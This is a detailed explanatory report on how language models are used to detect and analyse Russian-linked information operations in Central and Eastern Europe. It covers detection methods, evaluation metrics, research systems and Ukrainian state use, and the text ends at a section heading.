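# Language models in the defence of states against information operations: Central and Eastern Europe, NATO and fact-checkers

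## What are information operations, and what can a language model do against them?

An information operation is an organised effort to change what a population believes or does, usually with its source hidden or disguised. In Central and Eastern Europe, most of the documented ones serve Russian interests, and governments, NATO and EU bodies, and fact-checkers have begun to use language models against them, or plan to. A language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text. It can classify, summarise, translate, compare and write text, which helps analysts who face thousands of posts in several languages. It is much less useful for proving who paid for the posts, and it does not determine what a state may lawfully do about them.

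Information operations are one instrument of hybrid warfare, in which a hostile state combines means such as sabotage, cyberattack, economic pressure and propaganda while staying below open war. Definitions vary. NATO uses the term "hybrid threats" and includes irregular armed groups and even regular forces among the means. Hybrid CoE, a Helsinki centre that advises 35 states, explains in *Hybrid warfare* that it keeps the word "warfare" for the "hard end" of the scale, where covert activity gives way to open coercion. Politicians use "hybrid warfare" more loosely, and the looser sense is the common one. In both senses, the means are used together. In 2025, for example, drone incursions and sabotage in countries such as Poland, Romania, Lithuania and Estonia came with campaigns meant to steer how the public understood them, according to the fourth threat report of the EU's diplomatic service,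 the European External Action Service (EEAS, 2026).

### Why the EU's term is about behaviour

Disinformation is false or misleading content spread on purpose to deceive. When a person passes on the same false claim in good faith, specialists call it misinformation. Both terms focus on whether a statement is true, and by 2021 EU officials had come to think that this was the wrong focus. EEAS's *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed the term in its title, now usually shortened to FIMI, for a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that could harm values, procedures or political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated, and the actor may be a state, a non-state group or a proxy that either secretly controls. Manipulation includes using fake accounts, forged letters and cloned websites, as well as harassing critics into silence.

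FIMI is narrower than disinformation in that it excludes domestic sources, but broader in that the content need not be false. In its first threat report, EEAS (2023) gave the example of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, in which accounts hide who runs them and act together to make a narrative (a storyline that many separate posts support) look more popular than it is. They could do this even if every post were accurate.

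The EEAS had two reasons for the change. First, a citizen who believes something untrue and a contractor who plants it for money require different responses. Second, focusing on behaviour gives defenders more chances to intervene, whereas a fact-checker has to wait for a claim to circulate. In 2021 a shadowy marketing company asked online influencers to present allegations against Pfizer's Covid-19 vaccine as their own opinion. Some of them published the request instead, which probably kept the campaign from reaching many of its intended viewers.

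The definition is hard to apply because it depends on intent and foreign control, which are both hard to observe. The EEAS conceded in 2021 that proving intent is one of the main difficulties, and its solution was to infer intent from techniques that the same actor combines and repeats. Foreign control can be even harder to show. *Poland calls for EU action against AI-generated TikTok videos calling for Polexit* (Notes from Poland, 2025) describes a TikTok account that in December 2025 showed AI-generated young women in Polish national symbols, some of whom urged Poland to leave the EU, which is a lawful opinion. The Polish government declared that there was "no doubt" about Russian disinformation, but the use of invented speakers is evidence of manipulation, not of which country was behind it. Definitions also still vary, and *Artificial Intelligence and Foreign Information Manipulation*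 (Hanhijärvi, 2026) uses one that requires false or consciously distorted information.

### One campaign, from the account to the reader

Doppelganger is a Russian operation run by the Social Design Agency, a Moscow company under EU sanctions. Its best-known method is to copy real news sites, such as those of Der Spiegel or Le Point, fill the copies with invented articles and spread the links on social media. For Poland's 2025 presidential election, it tried the simpler method of posting links to genuine Polish media. *Illegal Doppelganger Operation* (Nazari, Voltsichina and Kryvenko, 2025) traced 279 such posts on X between 4 March and 4 April.

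The chain began with accounts that mostly dated from around the same day in February, though a few went back as far as 2011. These dates made the researchers suspect that the agency had bought the accounts, but they could not confirm it. Each account posed as a Polish citizen and posted a short opinion with a link to an article. The 43 articles came from 13 real outlets, including a tabloid, a respected daily and the public broadcaster. In all, 116 posts attacked the EU, 65 argued against Ukraine and 18 complained about the health service. Hardly anyone follows accounts like these, so a separate set of bots pasted the posts under ordinary users' tweets hundreds of times. Polish readers would therefore see the message as a reply to something they were already reading, apparently from a compatriot and with a link to a familiar newspaper.

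The number of readers is uncertain. X's data interface showed 1,547,221 views, but it also showed 256,549 shares that the researchers knew to be fake, each of which adds a view. They found only a handful of real Poles who had responded. A follow-up, *The Masquerade Continues* (Nazari, Kubs and colleagues, 2025), traced 321 more posts in April and May, with about 1.23 million views and over 271,000 fake shares. Some of these posts distorted articles that gave Moscow no support. In a random sample of 50 posts, the researchers found 26 with Russian-influenced phrasing or other mistakes, such as "ES" for the EU, after the Russian abbreviation.

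A fact-checker who opened the links would have found real articles, and Poles are free to dislike the EU or their hospitals. The deception was about who was speaking and how many people were speaking.

Other campaigns leave fewer mechanical traces. Before Moldova's parliamentary election of 28 September 2025, Russian-speaking "curators" used Telegram to run paid recruits, who had daily quotas of posts and comments. The curators told them to put the messages in their own words but to copy the hashtags exactly. For *Paid to post* (2025), the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), a group that investigates online manipulation, collected 28,708 posts in Romanian and Russian from 253 of the network's accounts. The posts had 55.4 million views. Reporters from the BBC and the Moldovan newspaper Ziarul de Gardă exposed the chain of command by joining the network under cover.

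### The scale, as far as anyone has counted

The EEAS recorded 540 FIMI incidents worldwide in 2025. Each incident groups related activity, and together they involved about 43,000 pieces of content, or roughly 80 each, and about 10,500 social media channels and websites. Ukraine was the target in 112 incidents, France in 107, Moldova in 94 and Germany in 71. Poland was the target in 17 and Romania in 14. The EEAS attributed 29% of the incidents to Russia and 6% to China. It did not attribute the other 65%, although they showed signs of coordination with Russian or Chinese networks. Attackers used AI in 147 incidents, up from 41 the year before.

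These figures cover only what the EEAS was watching. It calls its data a selective sample that does not include every region or language. X supplied 88% of the material, partly because its data is easier to get, so the figure is weak evidence of where Russian operators prefer to work. The count of 17 incidents in Poland does not mean the country had a quiet year. DFRLab's *Election report* (2025) presents a joint assessment by 28 organisations, which found a persistent threat to the Polish election alongside strong civic resilience. Incident counts also don't measure influence. Most of the large operations that the EEAS followed drew little response from real users. The only exception it made was for Storm-1516, which spreads staged videos through fake news sites and hired influencers.

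Information operations continued in June 2026, when a bot network called Matryoshka exploited a real dispute between Poland and Ukraine over the Ukrainian Insurgent Army of the Second World War, according to Kyiv Independent's *Fact check*.

### The steps of a defence

Defenders collect material, detect a campaign in it, attribute the campaign to someone, expose it publicly, report it to the platform and finally block or sanction those responsible. The order varies, since researchers often expose a network before anyone knows who pays for it. The EEAS recommends that the analysts of a threat work separately from those who respond to it but share information with them. Analysts establish what happened, while responders have to make a value judgement about whether a measure is proportionate.

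Collection means saving posts, videos and web pages from known channels and their amplifiers before the operators delete them. Ordinary software does most of this. A language model can translate and summarise the material so that an analyst who reads no Romanian can sort it. But most large platforms restrict access to their data, and a model cannot supply the posts they withhold.

A language model is most useful for detection. It can group posts that express the same narrative in different words, judge whether a text supports or opposes a named target (stance detection), and find new versions of a claim that someone has already checked (claim matching). It can also suggest labels from DISARM, a shared catalogue of the techniques used in influence campaigns. But the text alone does not show whether its author is real. Nazari and colleagues recognised Doppelganger mainly by its posting patterns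 and account profiles, and used its odd Polish as supporting evidence. In *Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation*, a conceptual framework that does not test any system, Scala (2026) urges caution because genuine grassroots movements also produce many similar messages at the same time. Better models will not remove this difficulty, because a sincere Eurosceptic and someone paid to pose as one can write the same sentence.

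Scala describes attribution as a series of stages. Analysts first identify traces, then group them into one operation, then link the operation to an operator or sponsor. The last stage is political or legal attribution, in which an institution assigns responsibility and considers a response. A language model can help to find and group traces. Linking an operation to a sponsor usually requires other kinds of evidence, such as payment records, intelligence or a reporter inside the network. Naming a foreign state as responsible is a political act, and someone must be accountable for it.

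Governments, research groups and newspapers expose a campaign by publishing what they know about it. A language model can draft and translate the text within minutes. People still have to decide whether to publish, because a warning can spread a little-known story to readers who would otherwise never have seen it.

A language model makes it easy to prepare reports to platforms, but getting the platforms to act on them is hard. In April 2025, Nazari and colleagues reported the Polish posts to X under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU law on how online platforms handle illegal content, systemic risks and users' complaints. By then X had removed 54 of the accounts, each after more than 30 days. A fault in the reporting tool blocked 130 reports, and X replied to the other 95 that it saw no legal ground under the DSA for removal. The researchers disagree, arguing that the sanctions on the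 Social Design Agency oblige X to keep the agency's content from EU audiences. Bluesky, a much smaller network, had acted against the same operation after a similar report that January. Both platforms had the evidence, so the quality of detection does not explain the difference.

Blocking and sanctions require a decision by people with legal authority. A court or regulator can order the removal of illegal content, and police can seize servers when investigating crimes such as fraud or illegal financing. EU sanctions can freeze a target's assets, ban travel and forbid others to provide services, but they require a unanimous vote of the member states in the Council. By the time of the EEAS report, the EU had sanctioned about 150 people and entities for FIMI under one regime and more than 50 under another. A language model can help assemble the file for such a case, but it cannot supply the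 legal basis, which will often be missing because FIMI is by definition mostly legal.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Suppose analysts have 100 posts, of which 20 belong to a hostile campaign. A detector flags 25 posts, and 15 of them are part of the campaign. Precision is the share of flagged posts that belong to the campaign, here 15 out of 25, or 0.60. Recall is the share of campaign posts that the detector flagged, here 15 out of 20, or 0.75. The other ten flagged posts are false positives, lawful or genuine posts that the detector flagged by mistake. It also missed five campaign posts.

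Researchers often combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which runs from 0 to 1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

The harmonic mean stays low if either number is low, so a detector cannot get a good score by flagging everything. But F1 doesn't show which kind of mistake a detector makes. A more cautious detector that flags 16 of the same posts and gets 12 right has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.60 and, again, an F1 of 0.67, but it wrongly flags four posts instead of ten. The two detectors may be equally useful to an analyst who reads every flagged post, but the difference matters to people whose lawful posts are flagged. The example also overstates the precision of both detectors, because far fewer than one post in five in an ordinary feed belongs to a campaign, and precision falls as that share shrinks.

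Scores from English-language tests may not hold in this region, where campaigns run in Polish, Romanian, Ukrainian, Russian and other languages. Russian is also the first language of many citizens, and a crude detector could flag their ordinary posts as the attackers'. Telegram matters because it is popular in the region and because operators organise on it in closed groups, where outsiders cannot easily collect data. The EEAS found many of the incidents aimed at Ukraine and Eastern Europe on Telegram, and DFRLab's *Gagauznews rebrands to launder sanctioned content into Moldova* (2026) describes a pro-Russian outlet aimed at Moldova that uses it as one of its main channels.

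## How does a monitoring system built on language models work?

A monitoring system is a chain of programs that collects posts and produces alerts and draft reports for analysts. Most of its steps are older than language models. Search tools already collected posts, and statistical software sorted them by shared words. A language model adds the ability to compare posts by meaning, even when they share no words or are in different languages.

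An invented example shows the steps. A team that monitors Poland, Romania and Moldova collected these ten posts on 10 March. The table gives them in English.

| No. | Language | Post | Account opened | Posted at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Polish | NATO is dragging Poland into someone else's war | 3 March | 09:02 |
| 2 | Polish | NATO is dragging Poland into someone else's war!!! #peace | 3 March | 09:03 |
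| 3 | Polish | The Alliance wants our sons to die for foreign interests | 3 March | 09:05 |
| 4 | Polish | My grandfather buried two brothers. I won't let NATO take my son to war | 2014 | 18:40 |
| 5 | Romanian | NATO is dragging Romania into someone else's war | 3 March | 09:04 |
| 6 | Romanian | 10,000 Romanian soldiers leave for Ukraine in May. NATO has ordered it | 4 March | 09:06 |
| 7 | Romanian | NATO is not dragging us into a war. It keeps us out of one | 2017 | 12:15 |
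| 8 | Russian | NATO is dragging Moldova into someone else's war | 4 March | 09:04 |
| 9 | Russian | Brussels is packing 10,000 Romanians off to die in Ukraine | 4 March | 09:07 |
| 10 | Russian | Why hold NATO exercises so close to our village? People here fear a war | 2011 | 21:30 |

### From a stream of posts to a group

Ordinary software collects posts by account, channel or search term. A search for "NATO" would have missed posts 3 and 9. A language model can suggest further terms, such as "the Alliance", but whoever chooses the terms and channels still decides what the system can find. For *LLM-based Detection of Manipulative Political Narratives*, Schneider, Steuber and Dreo Rodosek (2026) gathered 1,255,895 posts from the weeks before Germany's election of February 2025, four-fifths of them in German. On X they searched for the names of members of the Bundestag, so they were unlikely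 to pick up a narrative that spread without naming a politician. On Telegram they had to join groups, and most of the 219 they ended up in were right-wing and conspiracist.

Older systems then translated everything into one language and counted words. Lipianina-Honcharenko, Ihnatiev and colleagues, in *Method for Determining the Sentiment of Foreign News about Ukraine*, describe a Ukrainian program of this kind from 2025. It sends a news article through an online translator and counts the positive words (P), negative words (N) and neutral words (Q):

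score = 100% × (P − N) / (P + N + Q)

The result was right for 10 of 13 articles. A report on talks between American and Russian officials in Riyadh scored +10%, apparently because it contained the terms "peace plan" and "cooperation", although it also described Russian ultimatums. Current language models can work on the Polish, Romanian and Russian originals, so the translation is mainly for the analyst.

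The next step is to find copies. Post 2 is post 1 with exclamation marks and a hashtag, and posts 5 and 8 are translations with the country changed. Software that searches for identical text misses all of them. Researchers at VIGINUM, the French state agency that watches for foreign interference online, developed a method that can find them. *Unmasking information manipulation* (Richard, Giordani and colleagues, 2023) compares each pair of messages by spelling, language and meaning. The spelling distance is the number of letters one would have to change, add or delete to turn one message into the other, divided by the length of the longer message. Post 1 in Polish, "NATO wciąga Polskę w cudzą wojnę", has 27 letters. Post 2 adds the five letters of "pokój" (peace), so the distance is 5/32, or 0.16. Richard and colleagues count anything up to 0.31 as copy-paste. Above 0.31, two messages with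 the same meaning count as a rewording if they are in the same language and a translation if they are not.

Meaning is harder to measure. The usual tool is an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that a language model computes from a text. Training gives texts with similar meanings similar lists, ideally whatever their language. One can picture each list as an arrow and measure the angle between two arrows:

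distance = arccos(cosine similarity) / π

Arrows that point the same way have a distance of 0, and arrows at right angles have a distance of 0.5. Richard and colleagues made 12,000 test pairs, mostly with ChatGPT and the translation service DeepL. A threshold of 0.33, or about 60 degrees, separated matching from unrelated messages with a precision and recall of 99%. The test languages included Russian, but not Polish, Romanian or Ukrainian. On real tweets, the researchers used a stricter threshold of 0.2 because they preferred to miss some copies rather than report false ones. The method takes little computing power, and VIGINUM's *D3lta*, a free program based on it, needs only an ordinary processor.

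A narrative includes more than copied posts. Post 3 shares hardly a word with post 1, but it belongs to the same storyline. Clustering software finds such posts by grouping embeddings that lie close together. Schneider and colleagues used a program called UMAP to compress embeddings from 4,096 numbers to five, then another called HDBSCAN to find dense regions and leave out scattered posts as noise. Users don't have to specify the number of groups or their topics in advance. Older topic software relied on shared words, so it would have split the ten posts by language. With good multilingual embeddings, all ten can form one group, although a real system would need far more posts, and Schneider and colleagues set their minimum at 400.

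The group includes post 7, whose author takes the opposite view. Embeddings capture a text's topic better than its stance.

### Which claim, and which side?

Posts 6 and 9 make a claim that can be checked, that 10,000 Romanian soldiers are going to Ukraine. If a fact-checker has already refuted it, claim matching should find the refutation. Older tools searched a database of fact-checks for the same keywords, which fails when the post is in Russian and the fact-check is in Romanian. A newer system computes embeddings for the fact-checks as well, retrieves those closest to the post and has a language model judge whether they address the same claim. Most of the other posts express opinions or fears, so they contain few claims to match.

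A language model can detect stance, labelling post 7 as favourable to NATO and posts 1 to 6, 8 and 9 as hostile. A program that counts words may score both posts 1 and 7 as negative because they contain "war". Post 10 is ambiguous, because its author may oppose the exercises, the Alliance or neither.

A model's performance on this task depends partly on how its users prepare it. With zero-shot prompting, they write instructions without examples. This takes minutes to set up, but the model must reprocess the full instructions for every post. With retrieval, the system finds the labelled examples most similar to each post and adds them to the prompt. Someone must label those examples first, and the longer prompts cost more to run.

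Fine-tuning trains the model further on the labelled examples. Changing all of a model's billions of weights requires expensive hardware, so most teams use a shortcut called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves each original table of weights W as it is and trains two much smaller tables, B and A, whose product it adds:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns, and A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, together they hold 65,536 weights to train, or 0.4% as many. The additions are small enough that a team can keep several sets for one model. Rybár (2026) trained two opposing sets, one on pro-Kremlin texts in Russian and one on Western texts about the same topics, to test whether either helps a model detect pro-Kremlin narratives in Czech.

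*Understanding LLM Performance Gaps* (Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė, Vaškevičius and colleagues, 2026), written for the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence in Riga, compared prompting, retrieval and fine-tuning on about 1,000 texts in each of English, Lithuanian and Russian. Annotators had labelled each text's stance towards Ukraine, Russia, NATO, the United States and China. Retrieving five similar examples raised the F1 score by 0.07 to 0.20 over prompting alone. Fine-tuning with LoRA scored 0.02 to 0.38 higher than retrieval, though results varied by language. After fine-tuning, open models with 7 to 9 billion weights did better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4.1 did with prompting or retrieval.

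Kapočiūtė-Dzikienė and colleagues conclude that a team may gain more from tuning a small open model than from paying for premium access to a large one, and that the team also keeps control of its data. GPT-4.1 was already a year old when they published, so a current large model might well match the tuned small one. Tuning also takes labour, since seven trained annotators, three to a language, had to label the texts and settle their disagreements.

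### Asking several models

A team can put the same question to several models instead of improving one. Kula and Tamajka (2026), in *Multi-Agentic System Leveraging Open-Source LLMs to Mitigate Disinformation Threats*, based their system on how human annotators settle disagreements. Three annotator models receive the same prompt, and each returns a label with a justification. If the labels agree, a fourth model, the leader, records the result. If they differ, the leader shares the justifications with the annotators and asks again, for up to 20 rounds. If they still disagree, the leader decides. All four are open models, such as Llama, Kimi and DeepSeek. They cannot search the internet, because Kula and Tamajka want to flag disinformation before any fact-checker has written about it.

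On 152 Polish texts, the system caught 48 of the 49 that experts had labelled as disinformation (a recall of 0.98), but it also flagged 17 of the 103 legitimate ones, which lowered its precision to 0.74. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, working alone, had higher accuracy (0.91 against 0.88) but lower recall (0.84). These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about six legitimate texts. A newsroom that checks every flagged text might still prefer the four-model system because it misses less disinformation, though GPT-5.2 would be better for the writers of legitimate texts.

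In the other tests, the system only had to decide whether a text contained a claim worth checking, or one that could be checked. On 318 English texts, its accuracy was 0.80, against 0.79 for the small model GPT-4o mini, and fine-tuned models from an earlier competition did better than both. On 329 Bulgarian texts, it scored 0.80, against 0.78 for one of its own Llama models alone and 0.69 for GPT-5.2. The gain over the Llama model is about seven texts, which is small given that the system runs four large models, sometimes for many rounds. In Slovak, the system recognised 29 of 30 claims as worth checking, but all 30 came from fact-checkers' websites, so a program that flagged everything would have got a perfect score. Kula and Tamajka compared their system only with single models, so it is unclear whether the debate achieves more than a simple majority vote would.

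### Naming the narrative

After the posts are grouped, the next step is to describe what the posts in each group have in common. Older topic software returned a list of keywords, such as "NATO, war, soldiers, Ukraine" for a group of ten posts. A language model can write the claim they share as a sentence, such as "NATO is deliberately sacrificing our sons in someone else's war."

Schneider and colleagues used a language model to filter their 1.2 million posts before embedding and clustering those that remained. Their prompt defined FIMI, described storylines from known campaigns such as Doppelganger and Storm-1516, and gave examples. It also told the model not to flag ordinary criticism of the government or personal complaints about money. They ran it on an open model, Qwen3.5, in a version that needs at least two high-end graphics processors. Another instruction directed the embedding model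 towards "manipulative intent" instead of topic. HDBSCAN then found 41 groups and left out 30% of the posts as noise. A larger Qwen model wrote a label for each group that named the core claim, the enemy and the manipulative angle. The 15,379 posts in the largest group accused the government of deliberately endangering German children by letting in violent migrants and covering up their crimes. The 10,450 posts in the second largest claimed that Western elites were fuelling a proxy war against Russia for lobbyists' profit.

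To test the filter, one person read 200 posts without knowing which 100 it had flagged. The reader judged 66 of the flagged posts and six of the others to be manipulative. This gives a precision of 0.66, a recall of 0.92 and an F1 of 0.77.

The recall figure is probably too high for the full collection. Half of the sample consisted of flagged posts, but the paper suggests that the filter keeps only about a tenth of all posts. At the same error rates, 1,000 posts from the collection would include 66 that the filter flagged correctly and 54 that it missed, a recall of 0.55. The reader also replaced borderline posts with newly drawn ones, which removed the hardest cases from the sample.

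One false positive was a post telling a politician that the writer would vote for them only if their programme included "remigration", a far-right slogan for sending migrants back. The model explained that the slogan suggests a threat to identity, which matches one of the listed storylines, but the human reader took the post for a private opinion. The reader found the model's explanations logical in 95.5% of cases but disagreed with 40 of its 200 labels, so a coherent explanation is poor evidence that a flag is right.

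Schneider and colleagues argue that clustering corrects most of these errors, because a wrongly flagged post tends to end up as noise. This should work for isolated posts, but thousands of sincere voters who share a slogan also write similar posts, which form a dense group of their own. Schneider and colleagues did not measure precision again after clustering, and their method does not establish that a foreign state was behind any of the 41 groups.

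### Tagging conduct with DISARM

Unlike narrative labels, which describe content, DISARM records what a campaign's operators did. It divides a campaign into phases, phases into tactics and tactics into techniques, and gives them code numbers, so that a Polish and a Romanian team can record the same conduct in the same way. *Toward interoperable representation and sharing of disinformation incidents in cyber threat intelligence* (2025) applies it to a Russian campaign alleging that Ukraine had resold French howitzers. Under the preparation-phase tactic of developing content, the paper records techniques including "Create Fake Research" and "Demand Insurmountable Proof".

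Teams exchange such records in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a data format from cybersecurity. It represents an incident as linked objects, such as an account, a web domain, a technique and a suspected actor, which another team's software can load directly. The EEAS encoded all its incidents for 2025 in STIX. The free tool DISINFOX converts DISARM techniques into STIX objects, and its developers have tried it on 118 incidents. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) nevertheless calls DISARM "not yet ready for practical deployment", partly because standardisation is still limited.

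Tagging by hand is slow because an analyst has to compare a large set of posts with dozens of techniques. In *An Agentic Operationalization of DISARM for FIMI Investigation on Social Media*, Tseng, Toledano and colleagues (2026) gave this job to an AI agent designed with data sharing between NATO countries in mind. The agent is the language model Claude Opus 4.5, which can write and run its own database queries. After a first look at the data, it works through 14 rounds. In each round it selects a DISARM technique, such as T0049 (flooding the information space), and states what the data should look like if someone had used it, for example comments bunched into a few hours. It then runs the queries and scores the result from 0 to 10. Early rounds cover untried techniques, and later ones return to the most promising.

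The agent then splits its findings into separate claims, at most three per round, and tests them against the accounts' existing labels. To pass, a claim must state a clear threshold, such as a number of comments per hour. The odds of belonging to the campaign must also be at least three times as high for accounts that fit the claim as for the rest, and the difference must be statistically significant.

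Tseng and colleagues tested the agent on two collections. The first held 595,814 Telegram comments from around Moldova's 2025 election, posted by 30,297 accounts. The Ukrainian company OpenMinds had identified 584 of these accounts as bots and checked them by hand. On this collection, 16 of the agent's 42 claims passed. The second held 40,863 posts on X about the Chinese dissident Guo Wengui, from 617 accounts that the platform had linked to Chinese state campaigns and 157 ordinary accounts. On this collection, 8 of 42 claims passed. Tseng and colleagues emphasise that half of the rounds succeeded, but they counted a round as a success if at least one of its claims passed.

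The threshold is also low where campaign accounts are rare. About 2% of the Moldovan accounts were bots, so a claim that only just met the threshold, tripling the odds that an account was a bot, could still fit about 17 genuine accounts for every bot. In the Chinese data, 80% of all the accounts belonged to the campaign, which makes the 97% share among accounts opened in August 2018 less impressive.

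Even so, the agent led the Moldova researchers to more than 30 likely bots that they had missed. Its 15 rounds, including the first look, took about 35 minutes and cost $11.40. It overlooked pairs of accounts that repeatedly shared the same posts within minutes of each other. In the Moldovan data, it also missed accounts that were active for many days in a row or kept posting the same links to AI-generated videos. Tseng and colleagues therefore regard its output as a guide for analysts, who still have to classify the accounts. The final test also depends on labels, which do not yet exist for a new campaign.

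### Why the text rarely shows who is behind it

Posts 1 and 4 express the same fear, and analysts cannot tell from the wording which author is genuine. Doppelganger's odd Polish was a clue, but anyone can now use a language model to write fluent Polish. Even an exact match with a Kremlin slogan shows only that the author has heard the slogan or agrees with it. Analysts therefore need to examine how authors behave as well as what they write.

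Timing is the easiest to obtain. Posts 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 9 appeared within five minutes, from accounts opened on two consecutive days. The other three came from accounts that were years old and appeared at different hours. Richard and colleagues found a similar pattern in a set of accounts that Twitter had removed for spreading the Venezuelan government's narratives. Seventeen of them, all opened between 4 and 9 May 2021, copied one another and posted only between 6 p.m. and midnight Venezuelan time. But a larger group in the same set, which posted in bursts of an hour or two, promoted drinks and a television series as well as Mexican politicians, so coordination can also be commercial or domestic. Tseng and colleagues add that behaviour alone is not enough to distinguish two bot farms working at the same time, or bots from paid humans.

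Shared infrastructure can connect accounts to an operator. If posts 6 and 9 linked to two supposed news sites with the same registration details, and a site from a known operation also used those details, the analysts would have much stronger evidence of a connection than the text alone could provide. A shared server alone would be weaker evidence, because hosting companies put many unrelated customers on the same machine.

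Payment records come closest to identifying the sponsor, but a monitoring system rarely has them. Payments for web domains, advertising or recruits can link an operator to a client, possibly in another country. These records matter most when the people posting are real, like the paid recruits in Moldova, because their accounts could look entirely normal.

Analysts can organise the evidence before they know who the sponsor is. The EEAS and VIGINUM use the term "information manipulation set" for behaviours, tools and resources that seem to come from the same actor, even if the actor is unknown. The seven morning posts could be the start of such a set.

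### The alert and the report

Older dashboards raised an alert when a keyword suddenly became more frequent, so a minister's speech about NATO would also trigger one. A language model can add a summary, translated examples and reasons to the alert, and help decide what people should read first. According to the Reuters Institute's *How BBC Eye built a multi-agent AI system*, the BBC's investigative team used several agents to sort through ten thousand posts for an investigation of Russian nationalists.

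Scala recommends that analysts rate their confidence separately from how severe the harm could be. Here they could be fairly confident that the seven accounts are coordinated, but ten posts can do little damage. If the false claim about Romanian soldiers began to spread on the eve of an election, the severity would rise but their confidence would stay the same. When confidence is low and severity is high, Scala advises urgent monitoring rather than a public accusation.

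A language model can then draft the report. Scala calls for such reports to separate observations, inferences, confidence and recommendations. For the ten posts, the observations are that eight promote the narrative, one rejects it and one is unclear, and that seven came from new accounts within five minutes. The claim that the seven are coordinated is an inference. If the draft calls them "Russian bots", the analyst has to delete the phrase, because the evidence does not show who runs the accounts. The analyst also has to remove posts 4, 7 and 10 before the report goes to a platform, because their authors appear to be ordinary people giving their opinions.

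## Which governments in Central and Eastern Europe use such systems?

Ukraine's use is the best documented. Its Center for Countering Disinformation and its Ministry of Defence have both worked with Osavul, a Ukrainian company whose software groups posts by narrative and looks for accounts that act together. In Poland, the state research institute NASK monitors social media and websites, but its official project description does not specify the method. A Latvian university has built language-model tools for journalists and researchers. It is less clear what the region's other governments use, and some may use such systems even though evidence is lacking.

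It is easier to show that a government uses software sold as AI than that it uses a language model. In the table below, "in use" means that someone with direct knowledge describes the system as part of a state body's work, "pilot" means a trial or research project, and "announced" means a plan or agreement without evidence of operation. Official statements count for more than suppliers', because naming a ministry as a client can attract customers.

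| User | System | Status | Main evidence | Language model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine: Center for Countering Disinformation | Osavul | In use by 2023 | Supplier | Planned in 2023 |
| Ukraine: Center for Countering Disinformation | Unnamed AI tools | In use | Official statement | Unclear |
| Ukraine: Ministry of Defence | Osavul | In use by 2023 | Supplier | Planned in 2023 |
| Ukraine: National Security and Defence Council | Mantis Analytics | In use after the 2022 invasion, unclear now | Supplier | Unclear |
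| Ukraine: Centre for Strategic Communications | NWO.ai | Announced | Trade press | Unclear |
| Ukraine: Foreign Ministry | 24-hour response to hostile campaigns | Announced | Official statement | Unclear |
| Unnamed governments and militaries | LetsData | In use | Supplier | Unclear |
| Poland: NASK | DEEPMNTRG5 | In use | Official description | Unclear |
| Moldova: no state user named | Osavul | In use by the supplier | Supplier | Unclear |
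| Latvia: Rīga Stradiņš University | PROMPT | Pilot, finished | University | Yes |

### Ukraine's two centres

Ukraine set up two specialised centres in 2021. The Center for Countering Disinformation (CCD) belongs to the National Security and Defence Council, which coordinates security policy under the president. The Centre for Strategic Communications (CSC) falls under the culture ministry. The CSC runs information campaigns, prepares common messages for ministries and embassies, and publishes a database of Russian information attacks. It started inside the state news agency Ukrinform and became a separate agency in early 2025. Both centres monitor the information space and write public and classified reports about it, according to *Reinforcing information integrity*, the OECD's review of Ukrainian policy.

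The CCD tracks hostile narratives, briefs the Council and refutes false stories on Telegram, X and Facebook. It also reports posts to platforms, such as invented air-defence failures and deepfake videos of military figures, citing the Ukrainian laws they break. Much of its work is classified, so its public statements cannot fully describe its tools.

The best evidence that the centre uses AI comes from its head, Andriy Kovalenko, who wrote in *Artificial intelligence and the information war of the future*, "We work with AI every day, use it ourselves." This officially confirms use, but "AI" could mean anything from machine translation to a full monitoring system. The centre's published figures do not show which tools it uses either. Ukrinform's *Russia widely using AI in information warfare* reports that the centre counted 191 Russian operations since the start of the year that used AI-generated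 content and drew at least 84.5 million views. A team could compile such a count with a language model, with older software or by hand.

There is better evidence of how the CSC's analysts work. In January 2026 the CSC published a joint report with NATO's centre in Riga, based mainly on the CSC's own data. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment et al., 2026) traces a story that Georgian and Ukrainian soldiers had attacked each other, which at least 17 outlets linked to the Kremlin carried. Some cited the Russian state agency TASS, and others cited another agency, RIA Novosti, which in turn cited the Telegram channel of a known propagandist, Andrey Marochko. The analysts compared publication times and found that TASS had run the story before Marochko posted it, and that three of the outlets had published the same text and picture at the same moment. The supposed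 eyewitness source was therefore probably a cover for a story prepared elsewhere.

Another case concerned allegations of corruption in Ukraine. In 50 incidents, several Telegram channels reposted the same material within one to three minutes. Many of the posts came from a single channel, and the channels that forwarded them imitated local Ukrainian media. Eleven accounts left 19 nearly identical comments under the posts of well-known Ukrainian news organisations. The comments matched templates from a channel called Digital Army of Russia.

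The analysts did this with public domain records, the DISARM catalogue and TGStat, a website that shows a Telegram channel's audience, posting times and forwarding links. None of these tools requires a language model, although a model could help to find comments that reworded the template. TGStat's engagement rates can be hard to interpret. The channel of the pro-Kremlin commentator Yuriy Podolyaka, which has over 3 million subscribers, showed a rate of 55%. Smith and colleagues treat anything above 50% as abnormal, but acknowledge that a very loyal audience can produce the same figure as bots or purchased views.

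The CSC has also looked for AI tools abroad. MSSP Alert, a cybersecurity trade publication, reported the centre's agreement with NWO.ai, an American seller of a predictive AI platform, and the consultancy OODA. The centre hoped to anticipate attacks, but the agreement does not prove that it used the platform. In November 2025, the Foreign Ministry announced a partnership with the CSC to respond around the clock to campaigns aimed at foreign audiences. Interfax-Ukraine's *MFA, Center for Strategic Communications to launch 24/7 response* (2025) mentions AI in its headline, which could refer to the attackers' AI or the defenders'.

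Before the invasion, the state had a more centralised system. In 2021 the Council introduced a shared platform that combined monitoring data from several institutions for decision-makers. The OECD found that the government suspended the platform after February 2022 for operational security. In the same months, volunteers with experience in commercial data analysis began to offer help.

### Osavul, the supplier with named state clients

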